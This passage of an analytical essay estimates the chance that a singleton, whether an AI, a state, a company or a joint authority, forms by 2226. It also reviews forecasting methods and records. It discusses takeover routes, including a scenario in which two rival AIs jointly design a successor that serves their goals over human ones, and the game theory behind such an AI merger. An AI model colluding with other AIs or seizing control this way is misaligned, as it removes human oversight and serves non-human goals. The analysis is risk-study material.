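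Members of any winning bloc could also use the same strategy against each other. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of output and 51 of them join together to outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join the bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

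### Space, and the case of one company

Claiming energy in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system's energy, rivals that later matched its technology would still have to share the remaining 10%. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of output could claim much more than 60% of the energy.

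A single company would have a harder time. Davidson imagines one with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, while the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. The company's capital would have to double nine times, to $512 trillion, to exceed that. If its monopoly lasted nine more months, its capital would have to double every month. Davidson first estimated a doubling time of about a year after AGI, so the company would have to keep its monopoly for nine years even if nobody else built anything. He later decided that the company might have much better AI than AGI by then, which made the scenario more plausible to him, though he still considers it unlikely.

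Without accelerating growth, a country could still outgrow the rest of the world, but it would take much longer. If American output grew one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, the United States would go from 25% of world output to about 70% in two centuries. But it would have to keep growing faster for eight generations, which would also give other countries time to copy its methods and catch up.

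### Treaties and joint projects

Rivals could also create a singleton by agreement, if they set up an authority that none of them could later defy. Governments repeatedly discussed international control of AI in 2026, but nearly everything they discussed falls far short of such an authority.

The most concrete result came from a September summit between the United States and China. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to regular talks and a communication channel for serious incidents, but did not make clear which incidents would count. The talks' name is misleading because President Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. In November, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the governments were still developing the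 channel and planned to exchange methods for testing models.

At the UN Security Council, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for international standards and fast reporting of incidents, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also urged global cooperation. But the day before, Trump had told the UN that the United States "rejects" global regulation of AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

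Even if governments adopted all of these measures, each would keep its own army, taxes and AI systems, and could withdraw at any time. A hotline helps rivals avoid a war and common standards make their products safer, but neither gives anyone authority over the rivals.

A working agreement could even make a singleton less likely. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the US and China. If they are right, the two countries could keep an agreement out of self-interest, without a higher authority to enforce it. The agreement itself would not be a singleton, because limits on one technology would coordinate too little of the world's behaviour.

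A joint AI project would come closer to being a singleton. Suppose the United States and China pooled their chips and built one superintelligence. The governments would remain supreme if either could still switch it off or leave with half the chips. But the project would be a singleton, or very close to one, if it could stop either government from building a rival system. Governments know this, so they would probably insist on a veto.

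Treaties can also fail. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) describes a world where treaties keep any AI from gaining a decisive advantage, but it does not rule out a later singleton if the balance of power between developers, or between the AIs themselves, changes. That balance would probably change many times over two centuries.

### Bargains between AI systems

AI systems might make a deal that governments would refuse. In one ending of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the leading American and Chinese AIs jointly design a successor that replaces both. People welcome the deal as a peace agreement, but the new AI serves the goals of the AIs that designed it instead of human goals.

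Two AIs with different goals can both do better by creating a joint successor than by fighting. Suppose they are equally strong and a war would destroy 30% of the resources at stake. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 70%, so war is worth 35% of the resources to each on average. A successor that gave their goals equal weight would be worth 50% to each. If one AI had a 70% chance of winning, war would be worth 49% to it and 21% to the other. A successor that weighted their goals 70 to 30 would be worth 70% and 30%, so both would still be better off.

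The calculation shows why rivals would prefer a deal to a war, but they could get the same benefit by dividing the resources and staying separate. A merger is better only if separate AIs couldn't trust each other to keep to the division. But merging would require them to trust the successor's design, and each might suspect the other of hiding something in it. AIs might be able to inspect each other's code far more thoroughly than governments can judge each other's intentions, but nobody knows whether they could do it well enough.

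### Handing over decisions

People could also give AI control gradually, without anyone deciding that it should rule. When an AI drives more safely or chooses better drugs, people have a good reason to hand over that task, and each success makes the next transfer easier. After a few decades, they may be unable to take the decisions back. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could happen in government. Officials who spend all their time reacting to crises have no use for experts in long-term risk, so those experts leave. Within decades, governments lose the ability to plan for themselves.

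In November 2026, the leaders of AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should hand to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited Amodei's remarks about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI and an old product slide, disclosed in a lawsuit, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box", which, taken literally, describes a singleton. Mills also quoted Amodei as saying that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic told her that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

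Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by Mills's report, which it had published.

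Amodei also accused rivals of using phrases like "human control" as marketing while building the same kinds of products. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him.

For a forecaster, the products these companies build are better evidence than their leaders' stated aims. All of them sell AI that completes longer and more important tasks, and none publicly proposes to let AI govern. Amodei's distinction is clear for a car but less clear for a central bank. If an AI sets interest rates for thirty years and officials approve every recommendation, it may be hard to say whether the AI is still completing a task.

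Even if every government handed its decisions to AI, the result would not necessarily be a singleton. If each used a different AI, the world would still have two hundred separate states. Competition encourages governments to delegate, because one that decides slowly may lose to one that lets AI decide. Amodei has made a similar argument about autonomous weapons, which he thinks democracies may need if their adversaries deploy them first. But the pressure to delegate exists only while there are rivals. A singleton would be more likely if most governments used copies of the same model, or if their AIs began to coordinate.

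### A small group with a captured state

Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and clerks willing to obey, and have sometimes fallen when those people refused. AI could remove this check. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that a government with AI surveillance could control a population without "millions of citizens" serving as willing officials, and that the controlling group could keep shrinking.

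After capturing a state, the group would control only one country and would still need a route to global supremacy. It might be better placed than an ordinary government to use one. Davidson notes that a group with obedient AIs throughout the government and economy could block the sales that let rivals copy the leader's technology. An elected government trying this would face objections from companies that wanted to export and from voters who wanted cheaper goods.

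The chance of a singleton by this route is the product of the probabilities of its two steps. If a small group has a 15% chance of capturing a leading AI power by 2226 and, having done so, a 25% chance of dominating the world, the result is just under 4%. Capturing a small country would add almost nothing to this estimate, because the group would still face larger neighbours.

### Does history point towards one world authority?

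Bostrom offers a historical argument that doesn't depend on any particular route. People once lived in bands of hunter-gatherers, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and they have since built regional alliances and global institutions. He extends this trend to a singleton.

The last century fits the trend badly. If the trend is measured by the size of the largest political unit, it has recently reversed. The British Empire, which once covered about a quarter of the world's land, broke up. The Soviet Union split into fifteen countries. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today.

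Bostrom's argument works better for cooperation. Countries have more joint rules on trade, aviation and disease than they had in 1900, although there are more countries. But those rules depend on governments that can still refuse to follow them, so more cooperation doesn't necessarily bring the world closer to a supreme authority. Cooperation may even make one less likely, since a small country can stay independent more easily when it can trade with everyone and rely on allies.

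It is also unclear whether the pressures that created larger political units in the past would create a world authority. Bands and city-states often merged, or conquered one another, because they faced enemies. A world authority would have no outside enemy to hold it together. Fear of shared dangers such as nuclear war might do so instead, but neither the League of Nations nor the United Nations gained control over its strongest members, even after a world war.

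The historical base rate for world rule could be low or fairly high, depending on when the count starts. States have existed for about 5,000 years, or 25 periods of 200 years, and none has ruled the world. Laplace's rule therefore gives a chance of 1/27, or about 4%, that one will in the next 200 years. But no ruler could have governed the whole planet before messages could cross it quickly. If the count starts in 1866, with the first lasting Atlantic telegraph cable, less than one full period has passed. Counting it as one failure gives 33%.

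### How long a singleton could last

A singleton that formed in 2100 and collapsed in 2150 would not exist in 2226. Past empires fell to invaders, rebels, disloyal officials and quarrels over succession, and advanced AI could weaken most of these threats. Bostrom adds that a badly run state today may lose out to competitors, or its people may emigrate or copy a better-run neighbour. A singleton would face none of these outside pressures.

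Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most detailed case for durability in *AGI and Lock-in*. They argue that AGI would make it possible to store a set of goals digitally, preserve it almost without error, and have loyal AIs enforce it. These AIs would not age or have to be replaced by successors with new ideas, and a singleton could check each one against a stored original.

Error correction is the easiest part of this to calculate. Suppose a singleton keeps three copies of each item of data, each copy has a 1% chance of corruption every year, and it restores all three yearly by majority vote. Over 200 years, the chance that most copies of an item are corrupted in the same year at least once is about 6%. With nine copies, it is about one in 400,000. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, so it doesn't cover a deliberate change by someone who can reach all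 nine.

Storing the goals accurately also doesn't stop their interpretation from changing. Judges can come to apply a constitution differently even if its wording stays the same, and an AI would also have to interpret its instructions in situations its designers never imagined. The AIs' interpretations might all change in the same way, leaving the singleton intact but with different goals, or they might diverge and split it.

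*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the constitution of a global government could last extremely long if AI helped preserve it and no other states competed with it. Holden Karnofsky is more doubtful. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his own earlier case for societies that stay stable for billions of years "pretty hand-wavy". His doubt matters less here because this forecast covers a far shorter period, ending in 2226.

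Distance is also a smaller problem over two centuries. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, too slow for conversation but fast enough to govern a colony. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so if a settlement there rebelled, Earth wouldn't hear about it for more than four years. Few settlements could be that far away by 2226, and a singleton could refuse to send any.

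A forecaster can turn these arguments into a yearly chance of collapse, d. If singletons are equally likely to form at any time in a period of T years, the share still standing at the end is (1 − exp(−dT))/(dT). Over 200 years, this gives:

| Yearly chance of collapse | Average lifetime | Share still standing in 2226 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 91% |
| 1% | 100 years | 43% |
| 5% | 20 years | 10% |

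A human world government might well belong in the second row, while a superintelligence that securely controlled every army and chip factory would more plausibly belong in the first.

### Rough numbers for the slower routes

The estimates below assume that superintelligence arrives and that no project wins through a sudden lead. They are judgments, with less evidence behind them than the takeoff estimates. Each row counts only cases where its route is the first to produce a singleton, so the rows can be added. A captured state that outgrows the rest of the world belongs in the last row.

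| Route | Chance by 2226 | Main reason it isn't higher |
|---|---|---|
| One economy outgrows the rest | 6% | Rivals copy technology and keep nuclear weapons |
| Treaty, joint project or merger of AIs | 10% | Rivals can keep the peace without a common authority |
| Gradual transfer of decisions to AI | 5% | Several separate AIs would probably receive them |
| Small group captures a state and expands | 4% | The group also has to defeat or outgrow other states |
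| Total | 25% | |

Agreement gets the highest figure because it can succeed after many failed attempts and because the row includes authorities run by people. If only rule by an AI counts, halving this figure would lower the total to 20%.

The 25% total is the chance that a singleton forms, whether or not it lasts. The chance that one still exists in 2226 is about 23% if singletons last a thousand years on average, and about 11% if they last a century.

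## Combining the parts into one probability

Once superintelligence exists, the estimates above give about a 37% chance that a singleton forms by 2226. This is the 15.4% chance that one forms through a sudden lead, plus 25% of the remaining 84.6% for the slower routes. If superintelligence is 90% likely to arrive in time, the chance that it arrives and a singleton forms is 33%. Every input is a judgment, and a forecaster can also go wrong by combining incompatible inputs.

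### A worked example

The inputs below are illustrative. They are rounder than the estimates above and more favourable to a singleton.

- Superintelligence has a 90% chance of arriving by 2226.
- Takeoff has a 40% chance of being fast and a 60% chance of being slow, where "slow" covers everything that isn't fast.
- A singleton has a 70% chance of forming by 2226 after a fast takeoff and a 30% chance after a slow one.

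Given superintelligence, the chance of a singleton is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 46%. Multiplying by 90% gives 41.4%.

The same calculation may be easier to follow with 1,000 imagined futures. Superintelligence arrives in 900 of them, with a fast takeoff in 360 and a slow one in 540. A singleton forms in 252 of the fast futures and 162 of the slow ones, for a total of 414, or 41.4%. Since all the inputs are round guesses, a forecaster should report the result as "about 40%".

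### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time. It moves the probability of arrival by 10 percentage points, because that probability can't exceed 100%, and the others by 20.

| Input | Range tried | Chance of both by 2226 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 80–100% | 37–46% |
| Fast takeoff | 20–60% | 34–49% |
| Singleton after a fast takeoff | 50–90% | 34–49% |
| Singleton after a slow takeoff | 10–50% | 31–52% |

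The final probability depends most on the chance of a singleton after a slow takeoff, because slow takeoffs make up more than half of all the futures. Each percentage point added to that chance raises the result by 0.54 points, compared with 0.46 for the chance of arrival and 0.36 for either of the other two inputs. It is also one of the inputs with the least evidence behind it.

A shorter deadline changes which estimate matters most. If arrival were only 30% likely, changing the slow-takeoff figure by one percentage point would move the result by 0.18 points, while the same change to the probability of arrival would still move it by 0.46. Someone forecasting the next twenty years should therefore work mainly on estimating arrival, and someone forecasting two centuries on what happens afterwards.

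Setting all four inputs to their low values gives 14%, and setting them all to their high values gives 74%. Both results are unlikely unless the same mistake affects every input. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the usual way to combine them is to square the four swings, add them and take the square root. That gives about 16 points either way, or a range of roughly 25% to 57%.

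### Why the parts are not independent

It is always correct to multiply the probability that superintelligence arrives by the probability that it becomes a singleton given that it arrives. The mistake is to base the second probability on a general impression of how likely a singleton is, without considering what we would learn about the world from superintelligence arriving.

Suppose a forecaster considers two theories equally likely. On the first, advances in AI speed up further AI research, so superintelligence has a 99% chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 60% chance of leading to a singleton. On the second, progress is hard and gradual, and both figures are 20%. Multiplying the average chance of arrival, 59.5%, by the average chance of a singleton, 40%, gives 24%. The correct answer is 32%, which is the average of the two theories' products, 59.4% and 4%. If superintelligence does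 arrive, the first theory is probably right, so the probability of a singleton given arrival is 53% instead of 40%.

The error is smaller when arrival is very likely under both theories, as it probably would be over two centuries. Dependence can also work in the other direction, since a worldwide ban on AI research would make superintelligence less likely to arrive in time but a common authority more likely to form.

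### Leaving time for a singleton to form

A singleton that follows a fast takeoff would probably form within a few years, so the deadline hardly affects it. The slower routes need time. Suppose the 30% figure for a slow takeoff assumes that superintelligence arrives in the 2040s, with about 180 years left. A constant yearly chance of about 0.2% would produce it, and the same yearly chance gives much less to a late arrival:

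| Years left before 2226 | Chance of a singleton after a slow takeoff |
|---|---|
| 180 | 30% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 50 | 9% |
| 20 | 4% |

A forecaster might split the 90% for arrival into 60% with about 170 of the 200 years left, 20% with 100 years left and 10% with 30 years left. The average chance of a singleton after a slow takeoff is then 24% instead of 30%, and the chance of both arrival and a singleton falls from 41% to 38%. The correction is small because most of the probability of arrival comes early. It would be much larger for someone who expected superintelligence in the late 2100s.

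### How far apart defensible inputs can be

Davidson's central prior gives AGI a 35% chance by 2226, and multiplying that by 10% for a singleton gives a low estimate of 3.5%. The high estimate uses a 97% chance of arrival, which lies between the figures that the 2023 survey's rate for HLMI implies with and without a permanent barrier. Multiplying that by Anthis's 75% gives about 73%, 21 times the low estimate.

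The singleton figures account for about two thirds of that gap on a logarithmic scale. They differ by a factor of 7.5, while the arrival figures differ by a factor of less than 3.

The two results, 3.5% and 73%, are less opposed than they look because their inputs measure different things. The 35% doesn't take into account how good AI has become, the 10% is close to the 2020 survey's figure for one hostile AI given a catastrophe, and Anthis's 75% has no deadline. If the 75% already includes the chance that superintelligent AI arrives, multiplying it by 97% counts that chance twice. The gap between the results therefore shows how misleading careless multiplication can be, and is a poor guide to how much informed people disagree.

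### Ten steps to 0.4%

Longer chains have a further problem. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, builds its estimate from ten steps. It sets a high bar, requiring that AI and robots do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour and that they already do it at scale. The first two columns give the paper's probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps succeed. The last column is an illustrative revision for December 2026.

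| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 | By 2043, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 85% | 85% |
| AGI learns faster than humans | 40% | Not needed | 75% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% | 60% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Huge growth in chips and power | 46% | 99% | 80% |
| Regulation doesn't cause too long a delay | 70% | 90% | 75% |
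| Warnings from AI don't | 90% | 95% | 92% |
| Wars don't | 70% | 90% | 75% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 95% | 92% |
| Depressions don't | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 41% | 8% |

No single step looks absurd, but the product of ten moderate probabilities is almost always tiny. Even ten steps at 80% each would give only 11%.

Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave 74%. Someone who has seen a candidate pass four stages should give him more than a 50% chance of passing the fifth. Yudkowsky adds that 74% requires roughly 90% and then 80% for the last two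 stages, which would have sounded overconfident in advance. People who fear overconfidence choose lower figures, and the underestimates compound when the figures are multiplied.

Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that frozen people could be revived. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he wanted to see more examples before calling the method a fallacy. A commenter recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team, routinely broke questions into steps. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't show whether the numbers in any particular chain are right.

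Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection and discuss Silver's mistake. They say their steps are general enough to cover different technical routes. They also say their probabilities are properly conditional. In a world on course for AGI, they expect companies to build chip factories much faster and governments to be more likely to go to war. Their best evidence is that the same framework gives 41% for 2100. This shows the framework can produce a high number, but not that the inputs for 2043 are right.

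One critic pointed out that the chain has five ways for bad luck to delay AGI but none for good luck, such as an international race or a costly early AGI that makes key discoveries, to hasten it. Adding three such lucky breaks, each with a 5% chance of putting AGI back on schedule, raises the total from 0.4% to between 14% and 15%. Even a 1% chance for each raises it to about 3%. In his replies, Sanders called it very reasonable to include these scenarios and accepted that doing so gives "much higher numbers". He also conceded that the war figure might rely too much on where chips are made today. If chip production had grown enormously, less of it would probably be in Taiwan, and an invasion there would do less damage.

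The steps also affect one another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and cheap AI attracts the money to build more of them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest that anyone who thinks a group of steps will succeed or fail together should keep the probability of the least likely step and set the others to 100%. If the first five steps form such a group, their combined probability is the 16% for running costs, rather than the product of about 1%. That change alone raises the total from 0.4% to 6%. The 6% is an upper limit, since the five steps are unlikely to be perfectly correlated.

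The EA Forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite mistake a forecaster can make, which is adding up too many routes. Twenty separate routes to a singleton at 2% each would add up to 40%, even if nobody had a good reason to choose 2% over 0.2%. The 25% for slower routes is open to the same objection, although it has only four parts.

### The ten steps since 2023

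The early steps have gone better than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. They thought something fundamental was missing from AI's algorithms, and noted that GPT-4 had little ability to plan or reflect. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In Epoch AI's tests, AI still fell clearly short at carrying out whole research projects, so the revised figure of 85% allows for some chance of failure.

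The second step reflects a worry that AI might have to learn jobs as people do, through decades of practice in which each attempt depends on the last. In the paper's example, an AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés one after another any faster than a human can. AI has not needed decades of this kind of practice to learn programming and mathematics, because developers can train it on huge numbers of problems at once. The argument may still apply to some physical skills.

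Their most pessimistic step, running costs, has held up worst. They estimated that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. An AI that needed as many would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour to run on 2023 chips. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which is $300 an hour over an eight-hour day for all of that researcher's agents combined. Those agents can't do everything a person can, but they do a good deal of expert work at a tiny fraction of the predicted cost.

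Progress in robotics has been slow. Spending on chips and power has grown quickly. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined capital spend of up to $740 billion for 2026. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had expected growth in spending on AI models to slow as the models became expensive. They also predicted that nobody would spend $1 trillion on a single model by 2030, and nobody has yet.

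None of the five kinds of delay has stopped AI research so far. If the risk was spread evenly from mid-2023 to the end of 2042, having avoided them until now raises the chance of avoiding all five from 38% to 45%.

The revised total is 8%, twenty times the original. If the first five steps succeed or fail together, the same numbers give 27%. Forecasters who agreed on the probability of every step could therefore still reach totals that differ by a factor of more than three.

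Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034, which is higher than even 27%, but his AGI only has to be *able* to do knowledge work. On Astral Codex Ten, he uses "diffusion gap" for the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include that gap in their forecast and also require robots.

### Pooling several people's probabilities

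Someone could combine published forecasts instead of building one from parts. For example, the arithmetic mean of four probabilities for a singleton (10%, 50%, 64% and 75%) is about 50%.

The main alternative is to take the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability. The four figures have odds of 0.111, 1, 1.778 and 3. Their product is 0.593, and the fourth root of that is 0.877, which converts back to a probability of 0.877/1.877, or 47%.

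The methods nearly agree here because none of the figures is extreme. If the lowest were 0.1% instead of 10%, the arithmetic mean would fall only to 47%, but the geometric method would give 21%. Anyone who includes a figure like Hanson's "much less than one percent" therefore has to choose which method to use.

An advantage of the geometric method is that it gives the same result whether forecasters pool their probabilities before or after updating on shared evidence. Suppose two forecasters give 10% and 50%, and both then see evidence that is three times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Updating moves them to 25% and 75%, and the geometric method gives 50% in either order. The arithmetic mean gives 50% if they update first but 56% if they pool first.

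*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean with an example in which two experts give 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If exactly one expert is right and each is equally likely to be, 5.5% is correct. The worked example above also averages arithmetically, because takeoff will be either fast or slow and each has its own chance of producing a singleton. When several people have each weighed much the same evidence, the geometric method is usually the better default.

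Neither method helps if the forecasts answer different questions, even when the two averages are nearly equal, as they are for the singleton figures. Averaging a 10% chance of snow in London with a 75% chance of rain in Mumbai gives 42.5%, which isn't the probability of either event. Among the singleton figures, the 10% applies only if there is a catastrophe, and the 50% is an old Metaculus figure (now 33%) for one system's share of world output within five years. The Manifold market's 64% and Anthis's 75% are forecasts on the same question. Pooling all four counts that question twice and mixes it with two others.

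It is better to convert each figure to the chance of a singleton by 2226 before pooling them. Suppose an AI that outgrows every government has a 50% chance of forming a singleton by then, and that one forms in 20% of the other futures. Anthis's 75% then becomes 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.2, or about 43%. Suppose also that a singleton forms by 2226 in 60% of the futures where one system reaches half of world output in time, and in 25% of the rest. The 33% from Metaculus then becomes 37%. The converted figures are close enough to pool at 40%, but they depend heavily on the four guesses above. The Metaculus figure is also still conditional on transformative AI arriving, so the pooled figure isn't a joint probability.

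### How to state the result

A forecaster should publish a range along with the central figure. Sanders objected that a probability already expresses uncertainty about whether the event will happen, and wrote, "Confidence intervals over probabilities don't make much sense to me." He is right when the forecast is used for a bet, which needs only one number. But a range shows readers how far that number would move if they used other inputs they found just as reasonable.

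Using the illustrative inputs, a complete forecast might read:

There is about a 40% chance that superintelligence will arrive and a singleton will form by the end of 2226. Other reasonable inputs give 25% to 55%. The singleton may be an AI, a state, a company or a joint authority. It must be able to stop any rival on Earth or in a settlement within reach, but it need not last until 2226. The forecast accounts for possible wars, bans and pauses, so it still applies if they happen. The probability is this high because two centuries leave time to recover from most delays, and because a fast takeoff could put one project far ahead. It is no higher because today's leading developers are only months apart, rival states have nuclear weapons, and several powers could coexist without a common authority. The least well-supported input is the 30% chance of a singleton after a slow takeoff. If that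 were 10%, the forecast would be about 30%.

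## Checking how far the forecasts can be trusted

Nobody can score a forecast for 2226 until that year, but readers can test it in other ways now. They can check how the forecaster's earlier predictions turned out and which way the revisions have gone. They can also ask whether anyone has been accurate over such a long period, who would judge whether the forecast came true, how far the forecasters rely on one another, and how likely the argument is to contain a mistake. Forecasts of when AI will arrive do moderately well on these tests, while forecasts of a singleton do badly on almost all of them.

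### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the 1950s. They classed 62 as expert predictions and 33 as non-expert. In each group, about a third or more of the predictions put AI's arrival 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made: 21 of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

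Armstrong and Sotala call the clustering of predictions around twenty years ahead only weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. A date that far away is convenient because it makes the predictor's work seem important, and the predictor's career may be over before anyone can prove it wrong. They found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

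Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that their dataset had no column for expertise. The column they used seems to have recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" instead of a model or an argument. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

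The predictions still cluster, because 34 of the 95 (36%) fall in the 16-to-25-year range regardless of how they are labeled. Armstrong later regrouped the predictions by field and found that 54% of AGI researchers' predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of other AI researchers', 47% of futurists' and 13% of everyone else's.

Clustering doesn't prove that the predictors were careless, though. Someone who thought AI had a constant 3% chance of arriving each year would always predict a 50% chance of AI within about 23 years. The earliest predictions are a stronger reason to distrust the forecasts. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version with 65 entries, includes six from before 1980, and all six gave dates less than 30 years ahead, the dataset's median.

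### Recent forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made the opposite error. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, four of them about AI's performance on tests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the two groups had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

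| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the four probabilities in each column gives the outcomes a combined probability about 65 times as high under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That exaggerates the difference, because all four results largely reflect language models improving faster than people expected. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is nearer 2.5. This is a reason to give the experts' AI forecasts somewhat more weight, but someone who underestimated a test score could still be right about AGI.

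Neither group underestimated technological progress in general. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, which supports pooling forecasts.

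The Forecasting Research Institute also looked for a link between forecasters' accuracy so far and their beliefs about catastrophe by 2100, and found almost none. Epoch AI found a similar result in a survey of 421 people about AI in 2025. Those who expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. Respondents' median forecasts for test scores were mostly close, but they expected three leading developers to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. So although a good short-range record shows that a forecaster is careful, readers can't use it to decide whose long-range forecast to believe.

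The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is a rarer exercise, in which forecasters grade their own published scenario. They found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. For example, the scenario predicted that AI's score on a programming test would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, slightly exceeded the prediction.

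The estimated pace depends on how the predictions are scored. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%, but seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, so they weigh heavily in both figures. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note putting the pace nearer 75%. In August, Lifland and colleagues dropped some of the older predictions and estimated 70–90%. One published graph also showed the wrong trajectory for AI's coding time horizon. The horizon was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory shown, but at 1.04 times the pace of the one the forecasters had meant to show.

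One of the misses is relevant to the chance of a singleton. In the scenario, the leading company was three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but the AI Futures Project judged the real gap between the top American companies to be zero to two months.

These records don't support a standard correction, because the forecasts erred in both directions. Early AI researchers expected human-level AI too soon, and the tournament's forecasters expected too little progress. The AI Futures Project expected slightly too much progress in 2025, but was then surprised by how much METR found.

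### What a forecaster's revisions reveal

Anthis publishes a dated log of changes, which shows the median year for AGI moving four times:

| Date of change | Old median | New median | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 2062 | 2055 | Models explained their reasoning better than expected |
| February 2023 | 2055 | 2048 | More investment, and a race between Microsoft and Google |
| November 2024 | 2048 | 2036 | Enthusiasm for AI had not faded as expected |
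| March 2026 | 2036 | 2032 | No slowdown, and enormous spending |

In less than four years, the median came 30 years closer. All four changes went the same way, which is a warning sign.

A well-calibrated forecaster's current probability equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, so nobody should be able to predict whether it will rise or fall on average. If a forecaster gives AGI by 2050 a 60% chance but expects to give it 70% on average next year, they already have reason to say 70%.

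The likely direction of a revision can still be predictable if upward and downward revisions differ in size. A forecaster at 40% might have a 75% chance of rising to 50% and a 25% chance of falling to 10%. The average is still 40%, but the revision will usually be upwards, so a few small moves in one direction don't prove bias. The rule applies strictly to probabilities and only roughly to median dates. Each year without AGI should push a median slightly later, so a run of earlier dates is a little more suspicious than a run of later ones.

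If each revision were equally likely to go either way, four in a row would go in the same direction one time in eight. Most forecasters were also surprised by AI in these years, so Anthis's streak is mild evidence of updating too slowly. In November 2024, Anthis wrote of "overdoing this update" to make up for the earlier ones, but the next change still went the same way. Anthis has also raised the estimated probability of a single dominant superintelligence both times it was revised.

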